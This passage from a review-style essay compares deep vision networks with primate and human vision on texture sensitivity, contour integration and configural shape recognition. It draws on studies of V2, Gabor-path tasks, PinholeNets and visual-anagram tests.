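In 2013 Jeremy Freeman, Corey Ziemba and colleagues compared V1 with V2 in macaques. They synthesized images that reproduced the statistics of natural textures, including how the outputs of V1-like filters vary together across positions, orientations and scales. They also made noise images with the same overall mix of orientations and spatial frequencies but without those relationships. Most V2 neurons responded more strongly to the textures than to the noise, while V1 neurons did not. Brain scans of people showed the same difference between the two areas. People were also better at detecting natural structure in the types of texture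 that V2 responded to more strongly.

The hierarchical picture had led modellers to look for corners and junctions in V2, as Lee, Ekanadham and Ng did in 2008. V2's sensitivity to texture also fits the claim that later features combine earlier ones, because it comes from combining V1 outputs. At least some of what V2 computes from those outputs describes surfaces rather than parts of outlines. Texture detectors in the middle of a network are therefore not evidence that it has departed from biology.

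In 2022 Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner found something similar much further along the visual pathway. They synthesized images that contain the complex features of an object in a scrambled arrangement. People easily picked out a natural photograph from among such images, but Jagadeesh and Gardner could not do the same using scans of the human cortical regions that respond selectively to categories such as faces or places. The scans were good enough to predict how people sorted images into categories, so noise alone does not explain the failure. A model of macaque IT and several networks trained on ImageNet failed in the same way.

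Jagadeesh and Gardner suggested that this part of the cortex supplies a large set of texture-like features, which later processes can combine as a task requires. When they weighted the responses differently for each image, they could better distinguish natural arrangements from scrambled ones, so the responses contained some of the necessary information. On this view, people and networks differ mainly in how they use the features to make the final decision. However, brain scans pool the activity of many neurons, so they could easily fail to detect a minority of cells that respond to the arrangement of parts.

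These findings also help explain why a network designed to resemble the brain can have a low shape bias. Hermann and colleagues tested CORnet-S, whose structure follows the primate visual areas and which had the highest Brain-Score at the time. Its shape bias was 20.3 per cent, no higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's. Geirhos and colleagues had already cited two 2018 studies suggesting that networks predict activity in the human visual cortex mainly because they represent texture, rather than contours, in a human-like way. If so, a network can closely match recordings from the visual areas and still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

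## Whether networks join local contours into whole shapes

Burgert and colleagues' results with shuffled photographs suggest that an ordinary ImageNet network depends heavily on pieces of the image a few dozen pixels wide, but they don't show whether the network also registers how those pieces fit together. Samet, Kahlon and colleagues, who recorded people's brain responses to silhouettes, separate local shape features, such as the curvature of a stretch of outline, from configural or global shape, which comes from the spatial relationships between those features. Moving the claw of a hammer silhouette halfway down the handle preserves the claw's curve and the handle's straight sides, but the figure no longer has the shape of a hammer.

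To recognize an object by its global shape, a network must use the way the object's parts are arranged. A network that only detects a claw and a handle somewhere in the image has combined edges into parts but has not yet combined the parts into a whole shape.

### Scrambled and jagged silhouettes

In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reported that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to shape much as people are. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) noted that those networks recognized only about 40 per cent of silhouettes, and asked which part of the shape the networks used.

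An answer from AlexNet (2012) or VGG-19 (2014) counted as correct if the right category was among the network's top five out of 1,000. VGG-19 recognized 20 of 40 black silhouettes and AlexNet 15. VGG-19 recognized only two of 40 outline drawings and two of 20 glass figurines, all easy for people. Its mistakes suggested that it used local edges more than overall shape. For the silhouette of a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, its top answers included "warplane" and "stretcher", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear overall.

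Baker and colleagues then altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognized. In one version they rearranged the parts, and in another they kept the overall form but gave the outline a sawtooth edge. Two groups of ten people saw the altered figures among ordinary silhouettes of other objects.

| Silhouettes | VGG-19, correct label in top five | People, after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23–28% |
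| Outline made jagged | 0 of 6 | 92% |

Baker and colleagues report in their results section that people's accuracy on the rearranged figures was 23 per cent, but the scores they give for the six objects average 28 per cent. VGG-19 misclassified only one of these figures, a shirt, which it labelled "sweatshirt". People saw that the rearranged figures were not real objects, and one described the violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar".

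Six images are too few to support Baker and colleagues' conclusion that such networks have no access to global shape. VGG-19 gave the correct label about 2.3 times as much probability when the parts were in place as when they were scrambled, so the arrangement, or the contours that scrambling damaged, had some effect. The sawtooth edge also adds a misleading local pattern. VGG-19 often labeled the sawtooth images as curly-haired dogs, so this pattern may have outweighed information about the whole shape.

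Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, used a gentler alteration. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped one half and rejoined the halves, which left the outline intact except at the seam. People recognized these "Frankenstein" figures less well than the originals, while the networks did no worse. However, flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes it little, and a black silhouette can hide small differences in arrangement.

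### A hidden path among scattered patches

A network that uses a whole outline has to connect its pieces, a step that psychologists call contour integration. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) tests AlexNet on a standard version of the task. Each display contains 256 small striped patches, called Gabor patches, in an irregular 16-by-16 grid. In half the displays, twelve patches line up along a hidden path. Each of these has a matching display in which the same twelve patches keep their positions but have random orientations, so neither position nor density reveals the path.

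Doshi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of each AlexNet layer to distinguish the two kinds of display. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. No layer of an untrained AlexNet exceeded 60 per cent, and the best layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet reached 68 per cent. After they fine-tuned all the weights on the path task, the best accuracy was 94.3 per cent.

They had expected AlexNet to fail, so they checked whether it was using a shortcut. When they shifted the path's patches sideways by up to eight pixels, neighbouring patches stayed close together and similar in angle but no longer lined up end to end. Accuracy fell almost to chance, which shows that the network relied on smooth continuation.

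A rough calculation suggests why large receptive fields help. Consider only straight paths, and count a patch as aligned if it lies within 10 degrees of the path's direction, as one random patch in nine does. The grid contains 930 pairs of neighbours and 754 straight rows of four, including diagonals. The expected numbers of accidental alignments are

pairs: 930 × (1/9)² ≈ 11.5

rows of four: 754 × (1/9)⁴ ≈ 0.1

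A straight path of twelve patches contains eleven aligned pairs and nine aligned rows of four. A unit that covers two patches is about as likely to respond to an accidental alignment as to the path, but one that covers four will seldom respond to an accidental alignment. Doshi and colleagues propose that AlexNet's early layers pick out candidate alignments and its later layers, which have larger receptive fields, discard the accidental ones. They did not trace the weights, so their account lacks the kind of evidence that exists for curve detectors.

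Their evidence comes from "PinholeNets", which have as many layers and channels as AlexNet but much smaller receptive fields. The table gives the field size in the fifth convolutional layer and the accuracy on the path task after fine-tuning from that layer. Neighbouring patches are about 32 pixels apart.

| Network | Receptive field | ImageNet accuracy | Path task |
|---|---|---|---|
| P11 | 11 pixels | 45.6% | 52.3% |
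| P17 | 17 pixels | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| P31 | 31 pixels | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| P33 | 33 pixels | 53.9% | 70.7% |
| AlexNet, half the usual training | 195 pixels | 50.2% | 89.3% |

The half-trained AlexNet was no better than the larger PinholeNets at classifying photographs, but it was far better at finding paths. Doshi and colleagues also fine-tuned the PinholeNets from a later layer whose units have receptive fields covering the whole image. AlexNet still did best, so these large receptive fields did not make up for the missing intermediate sizes. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of receptive field size, because the PinholeNets' convolutional layers also lack AlexNet's max pooling.

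### How the path detector compares with people

In the same study, 78 people saw a display with a path and a matching display without one, for half a second each, and chose the one with the path. The path turned by 15 to 75 degrees from one patch to the next, and people did worse as it became more winding. An AlexNet fine-tuned on a broad range of angles didn't show this decline. Across 1,000 pairs of displays, the strength of its response correlated at only 0.19 with the proportion of people who answered correctly.

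An AlexNet fine-tuned only on paths that turn by about 20 degrees matched people much better. The correlation was 0.77, close to the limit of 0.79 set by the consistency of the human answers. Doshi and colleagues tried sixteen angles between 0 and 30 degrees and picked the best match, so the human data influenced the choice of network, though not its training. The angle is also plausible because neighbouring edges in natural images often differ in direction by about 20 degrees.

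### Why it matters that AlexNet has no feedback

AlexNet's success shows that a feedforward hierarchy, of the kind later researchers built on Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme, can integrate contours without sideways connections or feedback. Many researchers had assumed that contour integration needs sideways connections within an early visual area or feedback from later ones, partly because there seemed to be too many possible paths for one-way processing to handle. *Inter-element orientation and distance influence the duration of persistent contour integration* (2014) described a growing consensus that feedback plays an integral part.

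A network's success at the task does not show that the brain solves it the same way. Doshi cautioned in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* (John, 2025), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, that "This doesn't mean recurrence isn't important". He and his colleagues suggest that sideways connections strengthen promising pieces of contour early on and that later areas join them.

Other grouping tasks give less consistent results. A surrounding shape makes it hard for people to judge a tiny offset between two lines, but adding more copies of the shape makes the judgement easier again. Doshi and colleagues reproduced this effect, called uncrowding, by fine-tuning VGG-19, but only about two of eight training runs showed it clearly. Feedforward networks may also have trouble with contours that are not physically present. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*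 (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which AlexNet, trained to judge whether a figure was thin or fat, relied on the angles of the marks that suggest an illusory edge and failed to fill in the edge itself.

### Two objects from the same sixteen pieces

The path task tests whether a network can learn to join contours, but not whether it uses the joined contours to recognize objects. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested recognition with pairs of pictures made from the same sixteen square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

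They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by repeatedly estimating the noise and removing some of it. At each step the model estimated the noise twice, once for each object:

ε = ε₁(z) + Π⁻¹[ε₂(Π(z))]

Here z is the unfinished picture and Π rearranges its pieces. The model estimates the noise in z as a picture of a wolf (ε₁) and the noise in the rearranged version as a picture of an elephant (ε₂). Π⁻¹ puts the second estimate back in the original order so that the two can be added. Over many steps, the pieces come to form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

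The Configural Shape Score is the proportion of picture pairs in which a network identifies both objects. With nine categories, random guessing would score 1/81, about 1.2 per cent. Both pictures in a pair contain the same pieces, so a network that detected the pieces but not their arrangement would give both the same label and score zero.

| Model | Training | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
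| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer, standard | Labels | 23.6% |
| Vision transformer, rotary positions | Labels | 51.4% |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 models approached the human score. This qualifies the conclusions from 2018 and 2022, because some newer models clearly respond to arrangement. ResNet-50 does too, but much less.

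The BagNets all scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, even though their patches cross the joins between pieces. The tiny contours that form at those joins are therefore not enough to recognize the objects. However, a high score does not prove that a model uses the entire outline, because each piece is 64 pixels wide and two or three neighbouring pieces could form a recognizable head or trunk.

To find where arrangement begins to matter in DINOv2, which divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid, Doshi and colleagues stopped each square from using information from squares more than one or two steps away. The score fell sharply, most of all in the middle layers. Cutting off the nearby squares instead had little effect. In EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, pictures made of the same pieces produced the most similar activity in early layers. By the last layers, shared pieces no longer affected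 the similarity and pictures of the same category were the most alike, a shift that did not occur in ResNet-50.

### Which training makes a model more sensitive to the whole

Doshi and colleagues examined training on repainted images, training on adversarial images, and keeping only the most active units in each layer. All three methods raised the cue-conflict score, meaning that models chose shape over texture more often. They brought little or no improvement in the anagram score, which measures whether models identify both objects.

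The most successful training methods make a model relate parts of an image to the whole. DINOv2 trains one copy of a network on small crops of an image to match the output that a second copy produces from a much larger view. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learn to match images with captions, which usually describe the whole scene. Doshi and colleagues report that training a model to fill in missing pixels was less effective, perhaps because a model can often predict them from nearby pixels.

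Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to these training objectives, but DINOv2 and the caption models also learned from far more images than networks trained only on ImageNet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objectives. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) emphasizes large-scale data over architecture. But architecture had a clear effect in the anagram test. A standard vision transformer encodes the absolute position of each square in the grid, whereas rotary encoding represents the distances between squares. Switching to rotary encoding alone more than doubled the score of a model trained on labels.

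The kind of visual experience may matter as well as the amount. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) describes models trained on what human adults and newborn chicks see as they move around. Removing different kinds of experience from the training showed that varied views, linked in time, drove shape learning. This is plausible because an object's visible surface and edges change as the viewer moves, while the object stays the same.

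Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, had 50 people and 1,038 networks identify everyday objects, such as bananas and shovels, from fragmented black-and-white pictures. Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026), in *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, studied solid shapes represented by scattered points and, in one experiment, rearranged their parts. As their title indicates, they credit hierarchical abstraction with making models process such shapes more as people do.

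### What stacking layers provides

Training does not change the size of AlexNet's receptive fields, yet its accuracy on hidden paths ranged from below 60 to above 94 per cent. A stack of local detectors with growing fields can represent a long contour, but only if training sets the weights to do so. Training on ImageNet labels does little to encourage this. The PinholeNet with 11-pixel fields was only about ten percentage points less accurate than AlexNet at classifying photographs, although it could hardly find a path.

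A feedforward network can therefore build large shapes from small ones, as the hierarchical picture suggests, but adding layers is not enough to make it recognize objects by those shapes. At least some units in InceptionV1 depend on arrangement, such as the car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. To find out how much such units contribute to the network's decisions, researchers could show it the wolf and elephant made from the same pieces, find the first layer that responds differently to them, and test whether removing that difference changes the label.
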